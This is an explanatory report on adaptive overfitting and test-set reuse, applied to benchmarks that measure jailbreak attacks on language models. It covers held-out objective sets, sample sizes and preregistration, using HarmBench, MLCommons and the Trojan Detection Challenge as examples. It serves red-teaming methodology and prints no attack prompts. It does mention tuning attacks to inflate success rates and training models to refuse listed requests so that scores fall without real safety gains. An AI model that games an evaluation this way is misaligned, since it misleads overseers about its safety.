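Adaptive overfitting is the loss of validity that occurs when people revise methods in response to scores on the same test set. In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, measured it by the "adaptivity gap". For a score where higher is better, this is

adaptivity gap = score on the reused test set − true score on all items of that kind.

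Suppose an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 objectives, and its author tries 20 small changes to it, one at a time. Each change reverses the outcome on four objectives, and each reversal is equally likely to gain or lose a success, so no change helps on average. About six of the changes will still raise the score by chance. If the author combines those six and they affect different objectives, the new version will score about 65% on these objectives but would still score 50% on new ones.

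If the author had instead kept only the best single change, the score would have been three or four points too high. An evaluator who knows the number of tries can correct for this bias, called the winner's curse. Adaptive reuse can inflate the score more because the author uses earlier scores to build something new, which can combine many small lucky gains.

Adaptive overfitting also differs from contamination, in which test items end up in a model's training data. Adaptive overfitting can happen even if nobody sees the test items, because the scores alone carry information about them. Both differ from distribution shift, in which a score can fall on new items because they are harder or of another kind, even if nobody tuned the method on the old ones.

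Adaptive overfitting starts when an author revises the attack method after seeing its scores on the list. Many attacks also revise their prompts after each refusal, but this isn't adaptive overfitting, because a real attacker could do the same on a new objective.

### Why feedback breaks the usual guarantee

If researchers fix k methods in advance and score them on n test items, a standard bound limits the error of all the scores at once. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give it as

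probability that any score is off by more than ε ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n).

With 10,000 test items, there is a 95% chance that 100 scores are all within about 2.0 percentage points of their true values. For 10,000 scores, the margin is only about 2.5 points, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of scores.

The bound holds only if the methods don't depend on the test items, and a method built from earlier scores does. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) points out that a single round of feedback can be enough to break the guarantee. The author with 20 changes used one round. When an evaluator returns exact averages, the number of test items needed in the worst case grows in proportion to the number of questions asked, not to its logarithm. If the evaluator adds random noise to every answer, the number needed grows roughly with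 the square root of the number of questions.

One way to see the cost of feedback is to count it in bits, as Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) do in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If the feedback so far fits in b bits, the author could have received at most 2^b different messages, and so could have arrived at no more than 2^b different next methods. The bound has to cover all of them, including those the author never built. Putting 2^b in place of k gives a 95% margin of

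ε = √((b × ln 2 + ln 40) / 2n).

A score on 100 objectives can take 101 values, so it carries up to about 6.7 bits of information. After ten such scores, the guaranteed margin of error for the next method is 50 points, which is too wide to be useful. With 10,000 items, ten scores carry up to about 133 bits and the margin is 7 points. These are worst cases, and an author who isn't trying to exploit the feedback will usually overfit to the test set much less.

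### Climbing a leaderboard without improving

Blum and Hardt showed how bad deliberate exploitation can be. Their setting was Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Participants submit predicted labels for a test set and see their score on a public part of it. The final ranking uses a private part. Suppose every label is yes or no, and a participant knows nothing about the task:

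1. Submit many lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that scored better than 50%.
3. For each item, submit the label that most of the kept lists chose.

Each kept list is right slightly more often than chance on the public items, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The inflation grows with √(k/n). By a normal approximation, 1,000 random submissions on 4,000 public items would produce a final score of about 61%, and 100 submissions on 100 items would produce about 71%. On the private items, the same predictions would be right half the time.

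Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, limits how often a participant learns anything. The operator chooses a step size, such as two percentage points, and then follows these rules:

1. Keep a record of the best score published so far.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden labels without showing the result.
3. If the new score beats the record by more than the step, round it to the nearest step and publish it as the new record.
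4. Otherwise, show the old record again.

A participant who submits random labels soon stops getting useful feedback, because each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck. With a two-point step, there can be only about 50 records between 0% and 100%, however many submissions there are. This limits the possible feedback enough for a version of the standard bound to apply. With a suitable step, the error in the published record is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), which grows very slowly with the number of submissions. The drawback is that participants get an accurate score only for the best submission so far.

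Choosing the step in advance is difficult, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets it automatically by requiring a submission to beat the record by one standard error of the paired difference. This is a lenient test, roughly equivalent to a significance threshold of 0.15, and they describe it as a heuristic. When they applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the ranking hardly changed. That competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the result shows that the Ladder does little harm in such a contest.

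The Ladder also has a weakness. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, showed that participants who already know the answers to some easy items can use them to raise their scores a little at a time and keep receiving feedback. Adding noise to the published scores largely stops this. In his simulations, the best amount was about three times the score's standard error. For a score near 50%, that is about 1.5 percentage points on 10,000 items but 15 points on 100 objectives, enough to hide most of the differences that a red-teaming leaderboard is supposed to show.

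### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The theory shows what could go wrong, but not how often it does. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had been competing on for almost ten years, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They took the images from the same sources as the originals and followed the original labelling instructions. Then they ran a wide range of published models on the old and new sets.

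| Benchmark | Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AutoAugment PyramidNet | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues split the fall into three parts:

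old score − new score = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error.

Sampling error could account for only about one point on 10,000 images. To separate the other two parts, the team compared older and newer models. Later models had been tuned through more rounds on the same test set, so they should have lost the most if adaptive overfitting were the cause. Instead, they lost less, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

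The team favors the explanation that the new images were slightly harder. To see how much the choice of images mattered, they made three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs. The versions differed in how many paid workers had agreed that an image showed the object in its label. Compared with the original test set, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the version with the least agreement and 2.1 points higher on the one with the most. The choice of version therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points, even though all three had correct labels.

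The experiment can't rule out adaptive overfitting that inflated all the models' scores by the same amount, because the models would still have kept their order and the newer models' scores would not have dropped more than the older ones'. Recht and colleagues say that testing for this would probably require a new test set drawn from exactly the same distribution as the old one.

### More than 100 Kaggle competitions

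Kaggle competitions come close to that. Kaggle usually splits each test set at random into public and private parts, so both contain the same kind of items. Participants see no scores from the private part until the competition ends. In 2014, Dwork and colleagues cited differences between public and private scores on Kaggle as clear evidence of overfitting. Roelofs and colleagues checked this systematically in 120 competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

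The most detailed analysis covered the 34 competitions scored by accuracy. In most of them, the average difference between public and private accuracy was within two percentage points, and it was about as likely to be negative as positive. The four competitions with the most submissions (about 5,900 to 35,000 each) showed no large overfitting. In one of these four, public scores for the top 10% of submissions were about one percentage point too high.

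The results showed signs of milder overfitting. The researchers calculated how surprising each gap would be if only the random split had caused it. Gaps were most surprising among the top 10% of submissions and least surprising among each team's first submission, which is the pattern adaptive overfitting would produce. But some of these test sets had more than 100,000 items, so even a tiny gap could be statistically significant.

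Five of the 34 competitions had clearly larger gaps. One had a non-random split, and the other four had small test sets. In one, the public part had only 90 items, and in another, about 4,000 recordings came from seven people. Roelofs and colleagues don't count these as examples of adaptive overfitting, because small test sets also produce large gaps by chance. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 10,000 test items.

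### Why the damage was small

One explanation, offered by Blum and Hardt, is that researchers may behave as if the Ladder were in place. If they pay attention only to results that clearly beat the previous best, they learn little about the test set.

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that similarity between models reduces the overfitting caused by reusing a test set. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs and found that, on average, both models were right or both were wrong on 85% of the images. The figure would be 62% if models with the same accuracies made mistakes independently. All 66 models were right on 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong on 4.7%.

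This similarity reduces the number of independent chances for a misleading score, as it does with a company's hidden variants. Mania and colleagues calculated how many models researchers could test on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still have a 95% probability that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. The standard bound allows about 257,000 models of average accuracy. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold.

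This calculation applies to models fixed in advance. When researchers change their models in response to scores, the bound has to cover every model they might have built, and there can be far more of those. Mania and colleagues also prove a bound for that case, but it helps only if all those possible models are similar enough.

### Tuning every model on the test set

In October 2026, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert tested the practice directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that researchers choose before training a model. The textbook advice is to choose them on a separate validation set, but the team found well-known projects in which researchers chose them on the same data they used to report results.

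The team trained 36,000 models on five datasets. For each dataset and each of eight kinds of model, they made 30 splits of the data. On each split, they trained the model once with each of 30 randomly chosen settings, then picked the version with the best validation score and the version with the best test score. The difference between these two versions' test scores is the inflation from choosing on the test set.

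| Dataset | Examples available | Average inflation, by kind of model (points) | Models that overtook a rival when only they tuned on the test set | The same when all eight did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,767 | 1.3 to 2.8 | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| MNIST-1D | 4,000 | 0.7 to 1.6 | 3 of 8 | 0 |
| MRPC | 4,076 | 1.0 to 1.6 | 5 of 8 | 1 |
| CoLA | 9,594 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 4 of 8 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1 of 8 | 0 |

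In 35 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, tuning on the test set inflated scores by less than the ordinary variation between runs. When every model was tuned this way, the ranking hardly changed and the top model stayed the same. When only one model at a time was tuned on the test set, nearly half of the models overtook at least one rival.

Unequal tuning therefore looks like the main danger to a ranking. An attack paper has this problem if it tunes its own method on the scored objectives and runs older attacks with their default settings. But the experiment provides little evidence about adaptive overfitting, because random search ignores earlier scores when it picks the next setting. The team measured the winner's curse among 30 tries. They acknowledge that tuning by hand, or with a search method that learns from earlier results, could inflate scores more.

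### Leaderboards with more than one kind of winner

A month earlier, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) had challenged the idea that a benchmark is protected when people pay attention only to clear improvements. That protection works for a single score, because only a new record reveals anything about the test set. Many current benchmarks report several scores, for different tasks, for safety or for cost, and readers can weight them as they like. A submission that sets no overall record may still be the best under some weighting, which means many more submissions can reveal something about the test set.

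Allouah and Duchi calculated how large a test set must be, in the worst case, to keep the best score accurate under every weighting of the criteria. With k submissions and a fixed number of criteria, the required size grows with log k. Once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k, the required size grows with √k. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten. The √k requirement remains even if the leaderboard reveals only which submission is approximately the best, without its score.

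Allouah and Duchi also ran a version of the random-label procedure on past results from four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a "router" that used a random rule to send every question to one of two existing models. After thousands of submissions, a final router sent each question to the model chosen by most of the rules that had done well. One version of the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. The other showed a router's score on each task, unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. In each of 250 trials, they checked whether the final router ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

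| Benchmark | False winners, overall records only | False winners, scores by task |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56.0% | 93.2% |
| LiveBench | 76.0% | 88.4% |
| HELM Lite | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61.2% | 100% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out questions. Requiring a minimum improvement before revealing anything reduced false winners, but less when the leaderboard gave scores by task. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point minimum cut false winners to 8.4% with overall records but only to 66.8% with task scores.

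This was a deliberate attempt to make the leaderboard misleading, using up to 32,768 submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. But real benchmarks can have several plausible winners. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) ranked about 55 models on each of the 70 possible combinations of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a language benchmark. Six different models ranked first on at least one combination.

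### Does the reassurance extend to red-teaming?

None of these studies included attacks on guarded models, so applying their results to red-teaming is an inference. The strength of that inference depends on the size of the test set, the similarity of the competing methods, the amount of feedback and whether the objectives are public.

Red-teaming lists differ most clearly from machine-learning benchmarks in size. Common lists have 100 to 500 objectives, far below the 10,000 items that Roelofs and colleagues suggest. In the example of the author who tried 20 useless changes, each change reversed 4% of the outcomes and the final score was 15 points too high. With the same percentage, the inflation would be about 5 points on 1,000 objectives and about 1.6 on 10,000. Roelofs and colleagues set aside the Kaggle competitions with test sets as short as a red-teaming list as outliers, so their reassuring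 conclusion doesn't cover lists this short. The arithmetic applies to attacks as much as to image classifiers, but it doesn't measure how much attack authors have actually inflated their scores. This kind of inflation could account for a lead of 10 points, but probably not one of 40.

Some evidence from attacks themselves bears on similarity, but it is mixed. Maple and colleagues found that closely related configurations failed together far more often than chance would predict, but that three PAIR templates succeeded almost independently. Attack results also vary randomly in a way that a trained image classifier's answers usually don't. Larsen found that the same request can be refused on one try and answered on the next, which would reduce agreement even between two runs of one attack. Different kinds of attack are therefore probably less alike than ImageNet models, so the protection that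 Mania and colleagues describe is probably weaker. Calculating how much weaker would require results for each objective from many attacks.

Attack authors also get far more feedback than Kaggle participants. They usually run the evaluation themselves, so they can see which objectives failed and read the responses. One run on 100 objectives then gives them 100 bits of verdicts instead of the 6.7 bits in a single score, and the worst-case margin for the next version is already about 60 points. Public boards add more feedback. PandaGuard's board has four judges and 49 target models, so a single attack can have 196 different ASRs, and an author could claim a win on any of them. This resembles the situation in which Allouah and Duchi found the most false winners, but their routers chose between models answering ordinary benchmark questions. Their experiment doesn't test whether attack authors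 respond to feedback in a similarly harmful way.

Publishing a benchmark's objectives makes all of this easier but need not ruin the benchmark by itself. ImageNet's validation labels were public and most papers developed their models on them, yet the models' order still held on new images. But researchers had more than a million separate training images and used the validation set mainly to choose between trained models. An attack author who writes and revises a method on the same objectives that produce its final score is using them as training data. When Fregonara and colleagues did the equivalent by training models directly on their test data, every model scored between 98.9% and 100%. Attacks usually have far fewer adjustable parts than a neural network, so they can't memorise a list of objectives as completely.

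Public objectives also let model developers contaminate the benchmark. A developer can train a model to refuse the listed requests, which lowers every attack's ASR without making the model safer in general. This training could also change the ranking of attacks if some disguise a request well enough to avoid the learned refusals.

Recht and colleagues' comparison of older and newer models would also work for attacks. If later attacks lost more of their lead than earlier ones did on new objectives of the same kind, that would be evidence of adaptive overfitting.

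## Held-out objective sets

Researchers can compare older and newer attacks on fresh objectives only if someone has kept some objectives back. A held-out objective set is a list of objectives used only for the final score, never to develop an attack or choose its configuration. Any success that comes from an attack's fit to its development objectives should disappear on the held-out set, so the held-out score estimates how often the attack succeeds on new requests of the same kind.

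### What an evaluator can hold out

An author can fit an attack to a target model or a judge as easily as to a list of objectives. Evaluators can hold out any of these, and each choice supports a different claim.

| What the evaluator holds out | What a high final score then supports |
|---|---|
| Objectives from the same categories | The attack works on new requests of the same kind, against the same model |
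| Whole categories of harm | The attack works on kinds of request that its author never tuned it on |
| Target models | The attack works on models that its author never tuned it on |
| The final judge | The successes are not just responses that happen to suit the judge used in development |

Held-out objectives and held-out models detect different kinds of overfitting. If an author tunes an attack against a single model, the winning configuration may exploit a quirk of that model. Testing on new objectives won't reveal this, because the quirk helps on all of them. Testing on a new model would, but if the author reuses the old objectives, the score could still include a fit to those objectives. A claim that one attack is generally stronger than another therefore needs tests that combine new objectives with new models. New models are necessary because Fang and colleagues found that the better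 kind of attack on one model can be the worse kind on another.

### Near-duplicates on both sides of the split

Splitting a list at random does not guarantee that the test objectives are new. AdvBench, one of the most widely used lists, has 520 requests, many of which ask for almost the same thing. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, scored the similarity of every pair of requests. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of the requests had at least one near-identical partner. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, removed duplicates using software and manual checks, and counted just 58 different objectives in AdvBench.

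If the 520 requests formed 58 groups of about nine related requests, and an evaluator randomly put 100 requests in a development set and the rest in a test set, about 82% of the test requests would have a close relative in the development set. The other 18% would be new because all eight of their relatives would also be in the test set. Real groups are less even, so the exact share would differ, but an attack fitted to the development requests would score higher on much of the test set because of that fit.

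The remedy is to group similar objectives before splitting the set, and to keep each group on one side of the split. Grouping takes some judgement, since no similarity threshold is generally accepted. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, compared its 200 harmful queries by the short strings of characters they share and found 38 of them redundant, all from one source. A check like this can miss requests for the same thing in different words, so someone still has to read the list.

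Duplicates also make a score look more precise than it is. *FUSE* counts 200 queries with 38 redundant ones as 162 independent queries, so a margin of error that treats all 200 as independent is too narrow by a factor of √(200/162) ≈ 1.11. For AdvBench, the factor could be as high as √(520/58) ≈ 3 if all the requests in a group always succeeded or failed together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which use the measured correlation within groups and so also work when the items in a group are only partly redundant. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one.

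Moving to a different public list doesn't solve the problem either, because the lists share objectives. Of the 100 objectives in *JailbreakBench* (2024), 18 come from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench or the competition that preceded it. An author who developed an attack on all of AdvBench has already used those 18. If the attack succeeds on 90% of them and on 50% of the other 82, it will score 57% overall instead of 50%.

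*JailbreakBench* compares three attacks across its three sources of objectives and finds fairly consistent success rates, though often lower on the 55 original objectives. It suggests that the mix of harm categories explains the difference. Attacks fitted to the older lists would produce the same pattern. The sources contain only 18, 27 and 55 objectives, so a modest effect of this kind would be hard to detect.

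### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge (2023), a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, is an early example of a planned split. In its red-teaming track, teams built automated attacks against a fixed model. The phase rules allowed five submissions a day during development, from 26 July to 1 November, so a team could get feedback about 490 times. The development leaderboard did not affect the final ranking. In the test phase, each team had five submissions in total.

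Mazeika (2023) explained to entrants in *TDC 2023 Update* that the test phase used new objectives but the same target models. A high score was therefore evidence of performance on new objectives, but not on new models. The server returned only a score for each submission, not the model's responses, and the leaderboard stayed private until the phase ended. Each team's last submission counted, even if an earlier one was better. The organisers then took 500 random test cases from each of the top ten teams, and three people labelled each case, with the majority deciding.

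The organisers gave teams the new objectives during the test phase, because an attack can't be run without one. Teams could then run the target models on their own computers and adapt their methods for five days. The cap of five submissions limited feedback from the official judge but not from a team's own experiments. The short deadline protected the split, as did a rule that methods be fully automatic, which prevented teams from tuning an attack by hand for each objective.

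The 500 labelled cases also carry less information than 500 separate objectives would. Mazeika and colleagues count 99 unique objectives in the competition's dataset, so many of the cases must share an objective.

### HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues built a similar split into a permanent benchmark. HarmBench has 510 objectives, 100 for validation (their name for development) and 410 for testing. They sampled within each combination of harm category and request type, then adjusted the result by hand, so that both sets would contain a similar mix. Users may not tune an attack or a defence on the test objectives or on paraphrases of them. The benchmark also has a separate judge for development, but that judge made 26 of the final judge's 41 errors on a labelled sample, so the separation between them is only partial.

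HarmBench's main weakness is that it relies on trust. Both sets are public, and authors run the evaluation themselves, so nobody else can tell whether an author looked at the test results once or 50 times.

### MLCommons and the 15 development prompts

For the MLCommons benchmark, Maple and colleagues configured and ran the attacks themselves. They tested a range of documented configurations for each attack on about 15 development prompts, roughly one per harm category, against three models, and kept the configurations with the highest success rates. They excluded the development prompts from the 264 objectives used for the published results, so a configuration that did well on those prompts by luck could not inflate the scores.

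Fifteen prompts is a small sample for choosing a configuration. At a true ASR of 50%, a score on 15 prompts has a standard error of 13 percentage points. If two configurations have true success rates of 60% and 50%, with independent results, the worse one would be chosen about 29% of the time after testing on 15 prompts against one model, with ties broken at random. Testing against three models gives 45 responses per configuration, which would reduce this to about 17% if all 45 were independent. The models face the same 15 prompts, so the real figure is probably between 17% and 29%.

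If an attack had ten configurations that all had a true success rate of 50%, the winner would average about 70% on the 15 prompts. Scoring the winner again on other prompts removes that inflation. But because the choice is noisy, MLCommons may have picked a configuration weaker than the best available, which would make the target models look somewhat safer. This could also distort a ranking of the attacks if one attack got its best configuration and another did not.

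The target models were less completely held out. One of the three models used to choose configurations, Qwen2.5-7B, was also among the eight that the benchmark scored, and one attack used it to write prompts. Maple and colleagues noticed the overlap after running the benchmark and disclosed it. They calculate that removing that attack could lower Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe share by at most a tenth of its safe share (seven points if the unsafe share were 30%), which would not change its grade. The calculation doesn't cover the other attacks, which the choice of configurations also affected.

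The scored models also include later models from Google and DeepSeek, which developed the other two models used for tuning. Two of these later models, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave fewer unsafe responses when attacked than when not, so tuning the attacks on their predecessors evidently gave no great advantage.

The 264 objectives are also public, because MLCommons drew them from the public half of a collection of more than 24,000 prompts. It plans to use the private half in future. For now, a model developer can train on the plain requests but cannot see the disguised versions that the benchmark sends.

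### Choosing the winner by its held-out score

A held-out set gives an unbiased final score only if the evaluator chooses the winner before looking at it. *Claudini* (2026), a study of automated search for attack methods, used its held-out set for selection. It ran two searches of 100 variants each and reported the variant from each search with the highest success rate on 40 held-out queries.

The winner's curse applies when the best of many variants is selected by its held-out score, even if no variant was exposed to the held-out objectives during development. With 100 equally good variants, a true ASR of 50% and 40 objectives, the highest score would average about 70%, or about 64% if the variants' scores had a correlation of 0.5. A lead would be convincing only if it were much larger than the increase expected from selection alone.

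The evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing one variant by its development score and running only that variant on the held-out set. If development scores are a poor guide, the evaluator can instead divide the held-out objectives into two parts, choose the winner on the first and report its score on the second.

### How many objectives a comparison needs

A held-out set also has to be long enough to detect the differences that its users care about. For two attacks with one result each per objective, the usual formula is

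n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²,

where n is the number of objectives, δ is the true gap between the attacks, and V is the variance of the difference between their results on one objective. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%.

In an unpaired comparison, V is the sum of the two attacks' own variances. Each is p(1 − p), or 0.25 when the ASR is near 50%, so V is 0.5. Detecting a gap of ten points then takes

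n = 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.10² ≈ 390

objectives per method. A five-point gap takes about 1,570, because halving the gap quadruples the number.

Pairing the attacks, by testing both on the same objectives, reduces V to roughly the share of objectives on which exactly one of them succeeds. Wang found that for most pairs of language models, the paired variance is close to p(1 − p), half the unpaired value. If the same holds for attacks, about 200 objectives are enough to detect a ten-point gap and about 785 to detect a five-point gap.

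Pairing can save more objectives or none, depending on how often the attacks disagree. In the earlier example, two attacks on 150 objectives disagreed on 22 in one case and 82 in the other. Detecting a ten-point gap would take about 110 objectives at the first rate of disagreement and more than 400 at the second, where pairing would save nothing. An evaluator can estimate V from the development set before deciding how many objectives to hold out.

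The table shows the smallest true gap detectable with 80% power at each set size, for ASRs near 50%. The paired column uses Wang's typical value.

| Objectives | Example | Unpaired | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | MLCommons development prompts | 51 points | 36 points |
| 100 | JailbreakBench | 20 points | 14 points |
| 264 | MLCommons scored objectives | 12 points | 9 points |
| 320 | HarmBench test objectives without images | 11 points | 8 points |

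None of these sets can reliably detect a five-point lead at these rates. Evaluators need fewer objectives when success is rare. Distinguishing an ASR of 10% from one of 5% in an unpaired test takes about 430 objectives per method, instead of 1,570. Evaluators need more if the list contains near-duplicates or if they plan to correct for many comparisons.

Repeated runs can make up for some missing objectives. In Miller's example with 198 questions of widely varying difficulty, averaging ten answers per question instead of taking one reduces the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5. Even unlimited answers would reduce it only to about 6.6 points, because the noise from sampling questions would remain. For attacks, each repeat has to be a complete run with a new seed, which takes much more compute than asking a model the same question again.

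### A protocol for using the set

These examples suggest a procedure for a leaderboard operator:

1. **Develop.** Group the objectives by meaning and split them by group. Authors use only the development part, and give their rivals' methods as much tuning as their own.
2. **Freeze.** Before anyone runs the final test, the author hands over one configuration of the attack, with its code, response budget and number of seeds. The operator fixes the target models and the judge.
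3. **Score once.** The operator runs the new attack and its rivals on the held-out objectives, and publishes the result whatever it is.
4. **Log every access.** The log records who submitted what, when, and what they learned in return. It includes crashed runs and withdrawn entries.
5. **Replace the set when it is worn.** The operator publishes the old objectives and starts again with new ones.

Having the operator run the attacks keeps the test objectives hidden from the teams, unlike in the Trojan Detection Challenge, where teams had them. It also allows paired tests. These need results for each objective, which would tell an author a great deal about the set, but the operator can run the tests privately and publish only the difference and its margin of error.

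The operator can use the log to decide when a set is worn out. Suppose a set has 400 objectives and 20 authors each submit one attack, all with a true ASR of 50%. If the scores are independent, the highest will be about 4.7 points above the true ASR on average, even though no author has learned anything from the set. An operator who wants to certify five-point leads should replace the set before it receives that many submissions or require larger leads. Authors who submit revised versions wear the set out faster, through adaptive overfitting. The operator can test for wear more directly by running older and newer attacks, unchanged, on a new set and comparing how much their scores drop.

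### Cost, secrecy and ageing

The objection about compute is serious because some attacks require a great deal of computation. Beyer and colleagues calculate that GCG's default settings need 256,000 forward passes (single evaluations of the target network) per objective, so running it on 390 objectives would take about 100 million. They acknowledge that small sets let academic groups test ideas quickly, and mention a finding that 100 well-chosen questions can substitute for an ability test of more than 15,000 questions.

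However, choosing 100 representative objectives requires knowing how attacks behave on the full list, and a new attack may behave differently. A better way to save money is to develop attacks on small sets and run the full list only once. The number of objectives can also depend on the claim, since an unpaired test needs only about 100 to detect a 20-point lead. Beyer and colleagues point out that when every author picks a different subset to save money, the next author has to rerun all the older attacks, so the field spends more overall. If full evaluations are too expensive, they recommend small test and development sets that a dataset's creators define in advance.

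Keeping objectives secret makes results harder to reproduce. Outsiders can't check a hidden list for duplicates, badly worded requests or an unfair mix of categories. To address this, MLCommons keeps complete records and offers controlled access to authorised auditors and researchers. A member organisation has already reviewed the attack implementations. Controlled access is weaker than open publication because MLCommons decides who gets it.

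Releasing held-out objectives after a competition ends is a good compromise. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Starter Kit for TDC 2023 (LLM Edition)* lets researchers run their methods on the held-out data and judges after the competition and compare their scores with the official ones. The objectives can't serve as a hold-out set once they are public, but anyone can check the old results.

A list is also hard to keep secret when the target is a company's hosted model, because every test sends objectives to the company's servers. Maple and colleagues limited their first full release to open-weight models partly for this reason. Organizers who include hosted models on a leaderboard need the company to agree not to keep the prompts, or they have to treat each round of testing as partial disclosure.

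A list of objectives can become less useful over time even if it stays secret, because new models may refuse every request on it or newly published information may make some of the requests harmless. Replacing the objectives solves this but makes new scores hard to compare with older ones, since the new list may be easier or harder. MLCommons reported that attacks increased unsafe responses by an average of 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 of its benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading the drop as progress in safety, because the models, objectives, attacks and judge had all changed.

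An operator can make scores on the old and new lists roughly comparable by running a few frozen attacks against a few unchanged models on both. If the attacks' average ASR is six points lower on the new list, that list is probably about six points harder for attacks of that kind. This estimate has a margin of error and may not hold for an attack that works differently, so running all the competing attacks on the same list is still the safest way to rank them.

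## Preregistration of red-teaming comparisons

A held-out set prevents researchers from fitting an attack to the objectives used for its final score, but they can still switch judges, drop objectives or change the main comparison after seeing that score. Preregistration makes such changes visible. Before the final test, researchers file a dated record of their hypotheses, methods and planned analysis with a registry such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, and readers can later compare the paper with the record. Both registries let researchers keep the record private until they choose to release it, so rivals can't copy ideas from it before then.

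### What registration can and can't fix

Suppose a red team tries 200 configurations and notices that one does unusually well on cyber objectives. This work is exploratory and produces a hypothesis. If the team then registers the prediction that this configuration will beat a named rival on new cyber objectives, and runs that comparison once, the second study is confirmatory. Exploratory results are still worth publishing, but only the confirmatory p-value has its usual meaning, because the team chose that test before seeing the data.

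A registered report goes further than preregistration because reviewers judge the question and methods before anyone runs the experiment, and the journal publishes accepted work whatever the result. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) recommends the format to machine-learning researchers because it counters the preference for positive results and gives them feedback before they spend money on computing.

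Preregistration works best against unreported tries and changes to the outcome measure. Nguyen and colleagues used three judges, and the winner would have depended on which judge counted. Registering the choice of judge would have settled this in advance. Registering the other analysis choices prevents forking paths in the same way.

Preregistration does not correct a biased judge or a short list of objectives. Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) warn in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* that researchers can register a poor measure of success or an unrepresentative dataset. Gringras (2026) registered a poor measure for *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a study of how the software around a model affects its safety scores. The plan, registered on OSF, used a set of questions to test sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Gringras then realised that the questions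 didn't test a safety property, so an addendum added a different sycophancy benchmark and made the original questions a control. Readers can see the switch because the plan was public.

### Trials and debate in machine learning

Hofman and colleagues illustrate why prediction research needs registration. With the same data and model, researchers can reach close to 100% accuracy if they predict whether a social-media post will get at least ten re-posts, but explain only about 35% of the variation if they predict how many it will get. An author who tried both could publish only the first result.

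Their template has two parts. Before training a model, researchers record the question, the outcome, the data, the measures of success and the rival methods. After development, but before the final test, they record the finished method, its settings and seeds, whether they have already accessed the test data, and any changes to the first part. The author of an attack could complete the first part before tuning the attack and the second when freezing its configuration.

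Six PhD students tried the template in 90-minute sessions, using survey data to predict depression in teenagers. Several needed reminders to commit to one option instead of listing a few. One student had registered a way of filling in missing answers, later came to prefer another, and kept to the plan. Asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three students said they would keep to the plan, and the other three described going back to the test data. The trial showed that people can use the template, but without a comparison group it could not show that the template makes results more reliable.

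Conferences have tried registered reports. ICCV, a computer-vision conference, held a preregistration workshop in 2019, and NeurIPS held one in both 2020 and 2021. At the NeurIPS workshops, reviewers accepted papers before the authors ran their experiments. In *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023) saw no sign that the 2019 and 2021 workshops had changed normal practice.

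In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed that language researchers should preregister their studies. Søgaard and colleagues responded by setting out the arguments as a dialogue between a supporter and a sceptic.

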